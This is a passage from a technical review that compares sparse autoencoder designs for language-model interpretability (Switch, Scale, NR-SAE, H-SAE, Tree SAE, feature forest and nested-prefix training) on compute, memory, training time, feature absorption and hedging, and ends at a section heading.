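GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so this TopK SAE has one latent per dimension. SAEs normally have many more, and one this small has to merge concepts or leave them out. At an L0 of 128, it also uses a sixth of its dictionary on every token. Beating it shows that routing is better than using such a small dictionary, but few researchers would choose one.

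Compute isn't quite equal either, because the router has to score every expert. With 256 experts, Scale SAE computes 256 dot products in the router and 768 in the encoder, which together are a third more than the TopK SAE computes. With 64 experts, the difference is 8%.

Xu and colleagues describe Scale SAE as an intermediate design between a routed SAE and an ordinary one, but they don't compare it with a TopK SAE that has all 24,576 latents available. That comparison would show how much routing reduces quality. On biomedical questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Scale SAE recovered only about as much of the language model's loss as the small TopK SAE. It recovered slightly less at an L0 of 4 or below and more from 8 upwards.

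### Why do two groups disagree about the Switch SAE?

In the same equal-compute test, the Switch SAE did not beat the TopK SAE, although it had 32 times as many latents. Mudide and colleagues had found that the Switch SAE did beat it. Both groups trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 for 100,000 steps, using text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, but their SAEs had very different sizes.

| | Mudide and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
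|---|---|---|
| TopK latents | 24,576 | 768 |
| Switch experts | 2, 4 or 8 | 32 |
| Latents per expert | 24,576 | 768 |
| Activations per training step | 8,192 | Not stated |
| Part of layer 8 | Residual stream | Not stated |
| Better design | Switch SAE | TopK SAE |

The duplicate features that Xu and colleagues blame take up a larger share of a small expert, but expert size can't easily explain the whole conflict. Mudide and colleagues also trained a Switch SAE with 32 experts of 768 latents each, and in their equal-width test it recovered more of the language model's loss than a Gated SAE with 24,576 latents.

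If that Switch SAE performed equally well for both groups, a TopK SAE with 768 latents would have to rival a Gated SAE 32 times as wide. This is possible, since Gated SAEs did poorly in both studies and the groups measured loss recovered on different text, but it would be surprising. A difference in training seems more likely.

Xu and colleagues saw unstable training with one open expert, which also suggests that their router or learning rate may have been poorly tuned. Mudide and colleagues report no such instability and found that their one-expert SAEs learned faster than TopK SAEs. Poor tuning would make the Switch SAE in the later study do badly for reasons unrelated to duplicate features, and opening a second expert might then help mainly by stabilising training.

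The later paper doesn't report its batch size or which activations it used, and both could also matter. With 8,192 activations per step, each of 32 experts receives about 26 million activations over the full run, and a smaller batch would reduce this in proportion. Switch SAEs also perform worse on the outputs of attention and MLP blocks than on the residual stream, so the choice of activations could change which design performs better.

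The conflict makes Scale SAE's advantage over the Switch SAE less certain, because the Switch SAE baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be. It doesn't show that the Switch SAE fails at equal compute.

### Four ways to assign dictionaries

Bistras and Johnson avoid the difficulty of training a router by reusing the language model's own. In their design, called NR-SAE, the eight experts that the model selects for a token determine which eight dictionaries open. Each dictionary $i$ reconstructs one expert's output $y$ as

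$$\hat{y} = D_i\,\mathrm{TopK}_4\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E_i\,y + b_i)\big),$$

leaving aside a shared mean that they subtract first. The loss weights each output by the language model's own router weight, so the outputs that matter most to the layer count most.

They compared this arrangement with three others. Each selects up to 32 latents per token, four for each of the eight outputs. The last two columns give the share of variance explained, averaged over three training runs.

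| What decides the dictionary | Dictionaries | Latents in total | Available per token | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (NR-SAE) | 128 × 512 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Router rank, wide | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Router rank, narrow | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled expert | 128 × 512 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

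The wide rank-based version, with one dictionary for each place in the router's ranking, has as many latents in total as NR-SAE, so it tests whether NR-SAE does better only because it stores more features. The narrow version has as many latents available per token as NR-SAE, so it tests whether having fewer latents to choose from makes learning easier. The shuffled version keeps NR-SAE's exact structure but removes any lasting connection between experts and dictionaries.

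Bistras and Johnson evaluated the SAEs at three points in training, and each time NR-SAE's worst run beat the best run of every control. Between 2 million and 10 million tokens, a short training run, its reconstruction lead over the wide rank-based design grew from about 0.028 to 0.038, while its lead over the shuffled design shrank from about 0.183 to 0.131.

But the wide rank-based design can also duplicate features. The same expert can rank first on one token and fifth on another, so its features may need copies in up to eight dictionaries. Part of NR-SAE's lead could come from avoiding these copies. A single dictionary of 65,536 latents shared by all the outputs would avoid them too, and would be a harder baseline to beat. Bistras and Johnson trained neither this baseline nor an ordinary SAE on the layer's combined output.

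The shuffled design is handicapped differently, by having less training data. Its dictionaries have to cover every expert's outputs with 512 latents, as the narrow rank-based dictionaries do, but each is trained on only about 625,000 outputs, while each rank-based dictionary is trained on 10 million. This difference may explain much of the gap between 0.387 and 0.458, so the shuffled score makes the value of knowing the expert look larger than it is.

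### Predicting an expert's output

Bistras and Johnson also trained each arrangement as a transcoder, which predicts a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, so its latents describe what the component computes. All eight selected experts receive the same input but produce different outputs.

NR-SAE again did best, with 0.432. Its lead over the wide rank-based design more than doubled, from 0.038 to 0.085, while its lead over the narrow one stayed at about 0.06. Its lead over the shuffled design, which scored 0.118, grew the most, from 0.131 to 0.313. The task partly guarantees this growth, because a dictionary in the shuffled design receives the shared input but no information about which of the eight outputs to predict. The problem is milder for the rank-based dictionaries, which have information about an expert's rank but not its identity.

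The wide rank-based transcoder scored 0.347, below the narrow one's 0.371, although it has enough capacity to do at least as well by learning the same latents and leaving the rest unused. Its lower score suggests that 10 million tokens were too few to train it properly, or that the shared training settings suited it poorly. The lead of 0.060 over the narrow transcoder is therefore a safer estimate than the lead of 0.085 over the wide one, although the narrow transcoder has only a sixteenth as many latents in total.

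The comparison's procedure also slightly favours NR-SAE. Bistras and Johnson knew its results when they designed the final controls, and they had used the evaluation text while developing NR-SAE's activation rule. They disclose both facts and suggest retraining every version and testing on new text.

### What the native router contributes

Some of NR-SAE's gain may come from the limit on the dimensions that each expert can write to. An expert's output is a weighted sum of 704 fixed directions, one for each of its internal neurons. Bistras and Johnson propose an untrained baseline that keeps only the four neurons that contribute most to each expert's output. If this worked nearly as well, the learned dictionaries would add little. Each dictionary has only 512 latents, compared with the expert's 704 neurons, so it has less room to separate concepts. The baseline might also be readable, since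 Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons in such experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary language models. They argue for interpreting the experts directly.

Comparing the native router with a learned router over the same 128 dictionaries would test whether the native router chooses dictionaries better or only saves training a separate one. Bistras and Johnson left this comparison for later, along with tests of whether the latents are interpretable or preserve the language model's predictions. Their results cover one layer of one model at a single sparsity.

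They also didn't count duplicate latents. NR-SAE could easily have some, because if two experts write the same feature, each expert's dictionary needs a latent for it. But these duplicates might accurately describe the language model. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, which examines six mixture-of-experts architectures, finds that experts selected together can write into largely overlapping subspaces and still be useful together. So similar directions don't prove that one of two experts is redundant, or that one of two matching latents in their dictionaries is.

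An SAE trained on the layer's combined output, as in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), needs only one latent for a feature that several experts write. It can still split the feature across latents, and its reconstruction does not separate the experts' contributions. NR-SAE keeps those contributions apart, but to suppress the feature, someone would have to find its latent in every dictionary that has one.

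*From Directions to Regions* (2026) makes a stronger case for local copies. Its model, a mixture of factor analysers, divides the activation space into regions and gives each one a centre and a few directions along which activations vary around it. If this variation differs between regions, similar directions in two regions may describe local structure that one shared direction would blur. To tell useful copies from redundant ones, a researcher could merge the most similar latents in different experts and measure how much the reconstruction error rises.

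## What does each design cost next to nested-prefix training?

Nested-prefix training produces a hierarchy by changing only the loss, so it adds little overhead. The structured designs can differ from it in arithmetic per input, stored parameters, training memory and training time, and a design can lower one of these while raising another. For example, H-SAE needs hardly more arithmetic than a flat SAE with as many latents as H-SAE has parents, but it stores five times as many parameters.

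### Counting multiplications

In a flat TopK SAE with $M$ latents, the encoder computes one dot product of length $d$ for each latent, which takes $Md$ multiplications. The decoder adds $k$ directions, which takes $kd$. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same count. With 16,384 latents on Gemma 2-2B, where $d$ is 2,304, the encoder needs 37.7 million multiplications, and with $k = 32$ the decoder needs 74,000.

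Training also has to compute gradients. A simple implementation does about six operations per parameter for each input, but most of them involve latents whose value is zero. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines that skip the zeros. With these routines, only the encoder's forward pass still involves every latent, and the arithmetic falls by up to a factor of six. A structured design can therefore save much more only if it avoids scoring some of the latents.

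In the table below, $M$ is the total number of latents and $N$ is the number of experts. H-SAE has $m$ parents with $c$ children each, $k$ active parents and $s$ dimensions for each parent's children. The last column counts the latent and router scores that the SAE computes for one input, because training has to keep them in memory. The formulas cover the forward pass and omit small terms such as biases.

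| Design | Multiplications per input | Stored parameters | Scores per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | $Md + kd$ | $2Md$ | $M$ |
| Nested-prefix | $Md + kd$ | $2Md$ | $M$ |
| H-SAE | $md + kd + 2ks(d + c)$ | $2md + 2ms(d + c)$ | $m + kc$ |
| Switch SAE | $Nd + Md/N + kd$ | $2Md + Nd$ | $N + M/N$ |
| Tree SAE | $Md + kd$ | $2Md$, plus a list of parents | $M$ |
| Feature-forest SAE | $Md + kd$, with $M$ and $k$ summed over all levels | $2Md$, plus a list of parents | $M$ |

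Nested-prefix training has the same compute formulas as a flat SAE because each prefix reuses the work of the shorter ones. The example code from Bussmann and colleagues runs the encoder once, then decodes the latents block by block, adding each block's contribution to the reconstruction and recording the error. Each extra prefix adds little more than one squared error, or 2,304 multiplications on Gemma 2-2B. With five prefixes and 65,536 latents, the four extra errors add less than 0.01% to the encoder's 151 million multiplications.

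A nested-prefix SAE also replaces several SAEs of different sizes. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained one with prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. They estimate that this takes about as much compute as training the largest size alone, which is 57% of the compute needed to train all three separately. Someone who needs only the general latents can run a short prefix of the trained SAE. For example, computing the first 2,048 of the 65,536 latents in Bussmann and colleagues' SAE takes 1/32 of the full encoder's arithmetic.

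### H-SAE scores few of the latents it stores

The largest H-SAEs with 16 children per parent have 16,384 parents, 32 of them active on each input, and each parent's children share a four-dimensional space. The top-level encoder needs 37.7 million multiplications. Mapping the input into the 32 small spaces and back takes $2 \times 32 \times 4 \times 2{,}304$, or about 590,000, and the small child encoders and decoders add about 4,000. Together, the children add 0.6 million multiplications, or 1.6%, to the encoder's arithmetic. A flat SAE with the same 278,528 latents would need 642 million in its encoder.

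H-SAE avoids this arithmetic by checking the gate before it runs the child encoders, but it still has to store the child dictionaries of inactive parents. Each parent has 4,608 parameters of its own and another 18,560 in its child dictionary, so the child dictionaries raise the total from about 75 million to about 380 million. With 64 children per parent and eight dimensions, the arithmetic would rise by 3.2%, but the total would be 696 million parameters.

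Muchane and colleagues claim that an H-SAE with 64 children per parent matched a flat SAE that needed four times as much compute. Since the top-level encoder accounts for most of the compute, that H-SAE probably had about a quarter as many parents as the flat SAE had latents. It would then use less compute than the flat SAE but store about 2.3 times as many parameters.

The formula also leaves out the orthogonality penalty, which is computed once per batch and only during training. Multiplying the top-level encoder by the top-level decoder takes $m^2 d$ multiplications, or 618 billion. H-SAE uses batches of 32,512 inputs, so this adds 19 million multiplications per input, half as many as the top-level encoder uses and about 32 times as many as the children use. A standard matrix identity gives the same penalty from two smaller products and reduces this to about 5 million per input, which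 is still about nine times as many as the children use.

### Switch SAEs and the cost of the router

GPT-2 small has activations of length 768, so a flat SAE with 24,576 latents needs 18.9 million multiplications to encode each one. If a Switch SAE divides those latents among 16 experts, the chosen expert needs about 1.2 million and the router 12,288. Both SAEs store about 38 million parameters.

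The reduction in arithmetic grows more slowly as the number of experts rises, because the router has to score every expert. With 128 experts, the chosen expert needs 147,000 multiplications and the router 98,000, which together are 77 times fewer than the flat encoder needs. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* gives a 128-fold reduction, which leaves out the router. By the formula in the table, arithmetic is lowest when $N$ is close to $\sqrt{M}$, which is about 157 experts here. Beyond that, each added expert adds more multiplications to the router than it removes from the encoder.

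The FLOP-matched Switch SAEs use routing to store more latents rather than to reduce arithmetic. An SAE with eight experts of 24,576 latents each needs almost the same arithmetic as the flat SAE, but its parameter count rises to 302 million. H-SAE does something similar, but its children share small subspaces, so each child needs fewer parameters.

### Why Tree SAE and the feature forest save no arithmetic

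Cao and colleagues apply Tree SAE's gate only after the encoder has scored every latent, so the gate saves no arithmetic. A Tree SAE with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small needs 18.9 million multiplications in its encoder, the same as a flat or nested-prefix SAE of that size.

Revising the tree adds very little computation, so training a Tree SAE takes essentially as much arithmetic as training a nested-prefix SAE. For the last level of a four-level Tree SAE, finding how many children each parent should have takes on the order of 150,000 simple steps. This happens once every few thousand batches, and encoding a single input takes more than 100 times as much work.

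A different implementation could score the first level and then only the children of active parents. This would change which latents fire, because the gate would act before each level's selection. It would probably save less computation than H-SAE, because the parents that fire most often tend to have the most children, and it would still have to score every latent without a real parent. GPUs also work less efficiently on groups of different sizes than on H-SAE's equal-sized child dictionaries.

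The feature forest needs more computation and more parameters than a flat SAE because it trains four complete SAEs. Luo and colleagues train 30,720 latents in total to get a finest level of 16,384. On Gemma-2-2B, this raises the number of multiplications in the encoder from 37.7 million to 70.8 million and the number of parameters from 75 million to 142 million. A nested-prefix SAE could offer dictionaries of the same four sizes with only 16,384 latents, because its shorter prefixes are part of the longest one.

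After training, a reader can run the finest SAE alone with the usual amount of compute. But its children often fire without their parents, so checking whether a parent is active requires running the parent's SAE as well.

### Memory during training

All these groups use the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. Counting the parameter itself and its gradient, that makes four numbers per parameter, or 16 bytes at 32-bit precision. Training also stores the latent scores for every input in the batch, and Gao and colleagues found that these took up much of the memory.

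The next table applies this to Gemma 2-2B with H-SAE's batch size of 32,512. It compares the H-SAE with 16 children per parent to three ordinary SAEs, which could be flat or nested-prefix. The first has as many latents as the H-SAE has parents, the second has as many parameters as the H-SAE, and the third has as many latents as the H-SAE has in total.

| SAE | Latents | Multiplications per input | Parameters | Weights and optimiser | Latent scores |
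|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same top-level width | 16,384 | 38 million | 75 million | 1.2 GB | 2.1 GB |
| H-SAE | 278,528 | 38 million | 380 million | 6.1 GB | 2.2 GB |
| Ordinary, same parameters | 82,375 | 190 million | 380 million | 6.1 GB | 10.7 GB |
| Ordinary, same total latents | 278,528 | 642 million | 1,283 million | 20.5 GB | 36.2 GB |

With the same number of parameters, H-SAE has more than three times as many latents as a nested-prefix SAE and uses a fifth of the arithmetic. This is an advantage only if its child latents are nearly as useful as ordinary ones, even though 16 of them share four dimensions.

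The memory for latent scores depends on the number of activated parameters, not on the total, but Muchane and colleagues' claim that this holds for the whole training step is misleading. With 32 active parents per input, the average parent is active about 64 times in a batch, so nearly every child dictionary needs a gradient at every step. Adam also stores its averages for the few that don't. Memory use also depends on how the code groups the inputs, since copying the active parents' projection matrices separately for each input would take another 77 GB across the batch.

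Routing at equal total width reduces the memory for scores but not for weights. For the flat SAE on GPT-2 small, with batches of 8,192, the weights and optimiser take 0.6 GB and the scores 0.8 GB. Splitting the same width among 16 experts reduces the scores to 0.05 GB. With eight experts each as wide as the flat SAE, the scores still take 0.8 GB, but the weights and optimiser take 4.8 GB. Mudide and colleagues describe memory as roughly constant in that setting, which is true only of the scores.

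Peter and Søgaard report no memory overhead, since nested prefixes share their weights. Training does have to hold one error vector per prefix, but these take little memory. In Bussmann and colleagues' setup, with batches of 2,048, the four extra errors need about 75 MB, compared with 537 MB for the latent scores.

### Measured training times

According to the formulas, nested-prefix training should add almost no computation, but in practice it takes longer. Bussmann and colleagues found that five prefixes increased training time by about 50%. Peter and Søgaard measured an increase of about 25% with three prefixes and routines that skip zeros, and they say the overhead shrinks quickly as SAEs get sparser and larger.

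*Beyond SAEs* (2026) gives a third set of timings, on the small language model Pythia-160M. Nested-prefix training took 1.69 times as long as training an ordinary BatchTopK SAE when the dictionary was four times as wide as the activations. The ratio fell to 1.60 when the dictionary was eight times as wide and to 1.44 when it was sixteen times as wide. By the paper's count, nested-prefix training needs only a sixth more arithmetic, so most of the extra time must come from something else. One likely cause is that the code splits one large matrix multiplication into several smaller ones and moves more intermediate results in and out of memory.

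Using fewer prefixes would probably save time, but it weakens the hierarchy. When Bussmann and colleagues used three prefixes instead of five, the SAE recovered more of the language model's loss but had more absorption. Using ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly but made loss recovered and interpretability scores much worse.

The activation rule also affects training time. In *Beyond SAEs*, a BatchTopK SAE took about 30% longer to train than a TopK SAE with the same arithmetic. A nested-prefix SAE with BatchTopK therefore took about twice as long as a plain TopK SAE. Since H-SAE, Tree SAE and the Switch SAE all use TopK, a timing comparison with them should use a nested-prefix SAE with TopK too.

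Muchane and colleagues found that H-SAE trained slightly faster than their flat baseline, but the baseline used an auxiliary loss against dead latents, which H-SAE doesn't need. With their settings, this loss happened to require exactly as much compute as adding the hierarchy, but their simple implementation of it used much more memory and so ran more slowly. They did not try to make either model as efficient as possible. The result shows that the hierarchy adds little enough compute for other details to outweigh it, but it doesn't show that H-SAE is faster in general.

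NR-SAE is the clearest example that less arithmetic doesn't guarantee faster training. It took 10% to 12% longer to train than the wide rank-based version despite scoring a sixteenth as many latents. Bistras and Johnson found a similar gap, 10% to 16%, for the transcoders. Their timings exclude compilation and evaluation, so one-off setup work can't explain the difference.

| Comparison | Relative arithmetic | Relative training time | Source |
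|---|---|---|---|
| Five prefixes and BatchTopK | About 1 | About 1.5 | Bussmann and colleagues |
| Three prefixes and TopK | About 1 | About 1.25 | Peter and Søgaard |
| Nested prefixes and BatchTopK, on Pythia-160M | 1.17 | 1.44 to 1.69 | *Beyond SAEs* |
| H-SAE and a flat SAE with the dead-latent loss | About 1, without the orthogonality penalty | Slightly below 1 | Muchane and colleagues |
| NR-SAE and the wide rank-based version | 1/16 in the encoder | 1.10 to 1.12 | Bistras and Johnson |

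Bistras and Johnson did not find out where NR-SAE's time went. They suspect it went on sending outputs to the right dictionaries, on the small matrix multiplications and on the optimiser, which updates all the parameters in either version. In each training step, NR-SAE multiplies 128 batches averaging 1,024 outputs each, while the wide version multiplies eight batches of 16,384. GPUs and similar chips are usually much more efficient on a few large multiplications than on many small ones.

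The same problem could affect a Switch SAE. Mudide and colleagues expect it to save a lot of time when each expert runs on its own GPU, but they report no timings. The Switch SAE needs less arithmetic and memory than nested-prefix training, but no one has yet measured whether it is also faster.

Published training times for the two designs with learned trees don't match the amount of arithmetic they require either. Cao and colleagues trained a Tree SAE on 500 million tokens in under three hours on one A100 GPU, or the equivalent across several. Luo and colleagues needed about six hours on A800s, a closely related chip, to train a feature forest on 100 million activations. A single pass over that data would take about a quarter less arithmetic than training the Tree SAE, assuming six operations per parameter.

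The forest's hierarchy probably isn't the main reason for the difference in training time. Luo and colleagues describe its overhead compared with four separate SAEs as modest, and attribute it to the parent–child penalty and the scattered memory access that the random swap requires. If the overhead is modest, training the separate SAEs would also have taken most of the six hours. Differences in code, data loading or the number of passes could all contribute, so the two times are weak evidence of which design would be faster if both were well optimised.

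Data loading can limit training speed for any of these designs. Muchane and colleagues stored their activations on disk and found that keeping eight A100s busy required reading well over 1 GB per second. If the disk is too slow, reducing the SAE's arithmetic doesn't shorten training.

Nested prefixes add no computation after training. In *Beyond SAEs*, the nested-prefix and BatchTopK SAEs took equally long to run at every width. Gemma 2-2B, the language model that H-SAE interprets, needs roughly 2 billion multiplications per token, about 50 times as many as the H-SAE in the table. A flat SAE with the same total number of latents would need about a third as many multiplications as Gemma 2-2B.

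## Are the features and trees easier to interpret than those of nested-prefix training?

The gated designs already contain a version of the nested-prefix loss, so they aren't strict alternatives to nested-prefix training. If every latent in a Tree SAE had the imaginary root as its parent, no gate would close and the main training loss would equal the nested-prefix loss. The only difference would be that Tree SAE gives each level a fixed number of places, while a nested-prefix SAE lets all its latents compete for the same places. H-SAE's loss is a weaker, two-level version in which the parents-only reconstruction has a tenth of the weight.

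Cao and colleagues' comparison of Tree SAE with nested-prefix training therefore comes closest to testing what the gate and the learned parents add. There is less evidence for the other designs. Muchane and colleagues tested H-SAE only against a flat TopK SAE, and Luo and colleagues tested the feature forest against separately trained flat SAEs. Grandien and colleagues later compared H-SAE with nested-prefix SAEs on image data, and Shen and colleagues compared the forest with nested-prefix SAEs. The main tests of the Switch SAE and Scale SAE use flat or routed baselines, so they don't show how either compares with nested-prefix training.

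### Tree SAE against nested prefixes

Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs and nested-prefix SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with two or four levels. The main SAEs have 24,576 latents and L0 values of 32, 48, 64 and 80. To match sparsity, they set the number of active latents at each level of Tree SAE to the average for the corresponding block of the nested-prefix SAE, rounded to a whole number. At an L0 of 80, for example, the nested-prefix SAE's two blocks averaged 68.5 and 10.5 active latents, so they used 69 and 11 for Tree SAE. They also trained SAEs with 6,144 latents at an L0 of 8 and with 49,152 latents at an L0 of 64.

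They present most results as charts. The table gives their reading of how Tree SAE compares with nested-prefix training at each size.

| Measure | 6,144 latents | 24,576 latents | 49,152 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption and splitting | Better | About equal | About equal |
| Composition | Much better | Slightly worse | About equal |
| Automated interpretability | Better | About equal | About equal, but slightly worse with four levels |
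| Pairs passing the hierarchy test | Better | Much better | Better |

The composition score is the average cosine similarity between each latent's direction and the other direction in the dictionary most similar to it. A high score suggests that latents repeat one another's information, as a latent for "red triangle" repeats the information in a latent for "red".

At the two larger sizes, the gate and the learned parents make little difference to the latents themselves. Tree SAE and the nested-prefix SAE both have much less absorption than a flat TopK SAE, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the loss they share. Tree SAE's clear advantage at 6,144 latents is harder to interpret, because rounding matters more when only eight latents can be active. The second block of the four-level nested-prefix SAE averaged 0.41 active latents, while Tree SAE had one full active-latent slot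 at that level.

At 24,576 latents, Tree SAE also reconstructs activations substantially better than both the nested-prefix SAE and the TopK SAE. This is surprising because a gate only restricts which latents can fire. If the gate blocks as many selected latents as it did in Shen and colleagues' Tree SAE, the reconstruction also uses fewer active latents than the nominal L0.

Tree SAE's reconstruction advantage may come from how the auxiliary loss against dead latents was applied rather than from the tree. Cao and colleagues applied this loss only to the first level of Tree SAE, which improved reconstruction, but to the whole dictionary in the TopK and nested-prefix SAEs. They don't report a nested-prefix SAE with the same restriction.

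Tree SAE's lead on the hierarchy test is large, and it holds whether the pairs come from the tree or from a search by masked cosine similarity. But the two results aren't independent, because the search ranks pairs by activation coverage. Coverage is always perfect for gated pairs, so the search will tend to find the assigned children again. The test may also be easier for Tree SAE because a latent without children adds no pairs to its score, while in a nested-prefix SAE the search may propose children even for a latent that has none.

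The comparison also includes the Matching Pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical*. To choose its active latents, it takes the one that best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats this on what is left. It reconstructed activations better than any other design but did worse than even the flat TopK SAE on absorption, splitting and composition. Its latents were also the least interpretable, and their interpretability fell as more of them were active.

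Grandien and colleagues found the same contrast on image data, using activations from CLIP. The Matching Pursuit SAE left 6.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.7% for the nested-prefix SAE. But their usual search, which requires a parent to fire on nearly every input where its child fires, found no parent–child pairs in the Matching Pursuit SAE. When they searched by masked cosine similarity instead, the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of pairs. They suggest that subtracting each latent's contribution leaves little for similar latents to explain, so general and specific latents rarely fire together.

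### Does a gate prevent absorption?

A gate prevents complete absorption only between a child and its assigned parent, so a "corgi" latent elsewhere in the dictionary can still fire in place of the "dog" latent.

H-SAE removes part of the incentive for absorption. Each of its 32 active parents can have one active child without using another parent's place, so "dog" with its child "corgi" takes one place. A top-level "corgi" latent that has absorbed "dog" also takes one place, so absorption doesn't reduce the number of places used. But if "dog" and "corgi" are both top-level latents, using them together takes two places, and absorption reduces this to one. The parents-only loss doesn't discourage absorption in this case, because both latents are in the level it trains.

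Far more than 16 words start with S, so an H-SAE parent for that letter can't have a separate child for each one. Most latents for single S words would have to be elsewhere in the dictionary, where that parent's gate doesn't control them. The gate therefore probably explains only a small part of H-SAE's lower absorption on the first-letter test, and H-SAE's extra active latents may explain more.

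Tree SAE has the same gap, since any latent attached to the root can fire freely. But if that latent is in a later level than "dog", the nested-prefix loss still penalises "dog" for not firing. The loss protects nearly all the pairs that the gate protects, and many others, which would explain why Tree SAE and nested-prefix training have similar absorption scores.

A parent can also fire very weakly, just enough to open its child. The original first-letter test would miss this, because a parent at 1% of its normal strength still counts as active. SAEBench's version takes strength into account, so it suits gated designs better.

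Nested-prefix training doesn't solve the problem of weak parents either. Grandien and colleagues measured whether a parent fires more strongly when its most active child does. The average correlation was positive for every design, but in each one many parents fired more weakly as their children fired more strongly. Some cases of this soft absorption are reasonable, because a model may classify a picture as an egg with more confidence than as something related to chickens.

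### General latents that lean towards their children

The loss that prevents absorption can distort the general latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial data with a parent concept and a child concept. The child was present in a fifth of the inputs that contained the parent. The latent learned a mix of both directions, with the child's at about a quarter of the parent's strength, because this reduced the average error.

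They call this feature hedging. It gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, while absorption gets worse with width. A short prefix is in effect a narrow SAE, so nested-prefix training reduces absorption but increases hedging. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found far more hedging at widths of 4,096 and below, although some remained at 65,536.

A gate doesn't prevent hedging, but the weight on the parents-only reconstruction affects how much there is. Suppose that a share $p$ of dog tokens are corgi tokens, and that "dog" always fires with a value of 1 and has the direction $(1, h)$, where $h$ is the unwanted corgi part. A "corgi" child corrects the full reconstruction on corgi tokens, but nothing corrects it on other dogs. If the parents-only reconstruction has weight $\beta$, the average loss is

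$$(1-p)h^2 + \beta\big[(1-p)h^2 + p(1-h)^2\big],$$

which is lowest at

$$h = \frac{\beta p}{1+\beta-p}.$$

When $p = 0.2$, $h$ is 0.11 with equal weights, as in a two-level Tree SAE or nested-prefix SAE, and 0.02 with H-SAE's weight of 0.1.

Without a gate, lowering this weight lets absorption return. Chanin and colleagues found that the two effects roughly cancelled at a weight of 0.25 on artificial data with one parent and three children, but they showed that no single weight suits every hierarchy. On Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs with five prefixes and multiplied the weight by 0.75 at each step from the longest prefix to the shortest. Compared with equal weights, this improved feature splitting, sparse probing and a test of whether switching latents off affects only the intended concept, while absorption remained low. Scores on a related test, which removes misleading cues from a classifier,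 were better with higher weights on the short prefixes, and they couldn't explain the difference.

This suggests that a more useful role for the gate may be to allow a low weight on the parents-only loss. The gate already prevents an assigned child from firing without its parent, so the loss only has to keep the parent from becoming too weak. H-SAE uses a low weight, but Tree SAE weights every level equally and so gives up this possible advantage. Comparing Tree SAEs and nested-prefix SAEs over a range of weights would show whether the gate allows less hedging at the same level of absorption.

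### Data with a known hierarchy

Nobody knows the complete list of concepts in a language model, so artificial data offers a more direct test. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, with four children per parent and up to three levels below each root. A child can be present only when its parent is, siblings never appear together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The other features are not in any tree, and many features are correlated across trees.

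They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. They matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and measured how well the latent's firing predicted that feature. Nested-prefix SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. They also did best on trees with two children per parent and up to six levels below the root. Their lead disappeared at low L0, apparently because many latents died. Supervised probes reached an F1 score of 0.974, so a linear method could recover information that the SAEs missed.

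The Matching Pursuit SAE again reconstructed best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between feature directions by reducing the number of dimensions, it reconstructed better but matched the true features less well. They conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps between directions. This result is a good reason not to treat Tree SAE's better reconstruction on GPT-2 as evidence of better features.

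None of the SAEs in this benchmark has a gate, although the data suits gated designs unusually well. The generator sets a child to zero whenever its parent is zero, as a gate does, and it never activates siblings together, which matches H-SAE's limit of one child per parent. If a gated SAE couldn't beat nested-prefix training here, it would be hard to argue that the gate helps on real activations. The benchmark scores individual latents and not the links between them, so it would need an extra measure to test the trees.

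Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, approach the question through the cost of each way of representing a family of concepts. In their model, every child concept is a shared family direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$, and $k$ children are present at once. Suppose each active latent costs $\lambda$. Using a separate latent for each child costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using only the family direction costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The family direction alone is therefore cheaper when

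$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With two children present and $\alpha = 1$, this happens above a cost of 2. With only one child present, it never happens.

In what Zhang and colleagues call absorption, the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear. This is nearly the reverse of the usual sense, in which a "corgi" latent absorbs "dog". They argue that nested-prefix training makes this result more likely. If the shortest prefix already supplies the family direction, each extra child latent reduces the error by only $\alpha^2$, so it's worth using only when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 1.5$, a flat SAE would keep the two child latents, while a nested-prefix SAE would drop them. Nested-prefix training could therefore reduce absorption in the usual sense and still lose specific concepts.

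They present the nested-prefix threshold as a hypothesis, since it assumes that the shortest prefix learns exactly the family direction. The evidence for the basic formula is also limited. The formula predicted the change in all 30 settings of an exact loss calculation, but this mostly checks the algebra. When they trained TopK SAEs, the change occurred close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

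Their main tests on a real language model, Pythia-160M, used flat TopK SAEs. They also tried nested-prefix SAEs on its activations, but did not test a gated design. By the same reasoning, H-SAE should easily keep one specific concept per family, because an active parent always has room for a child. If two children were present, H-SAE would lose one of them unless another parent represented it.

### Links that come with the SAE and links found afterwards

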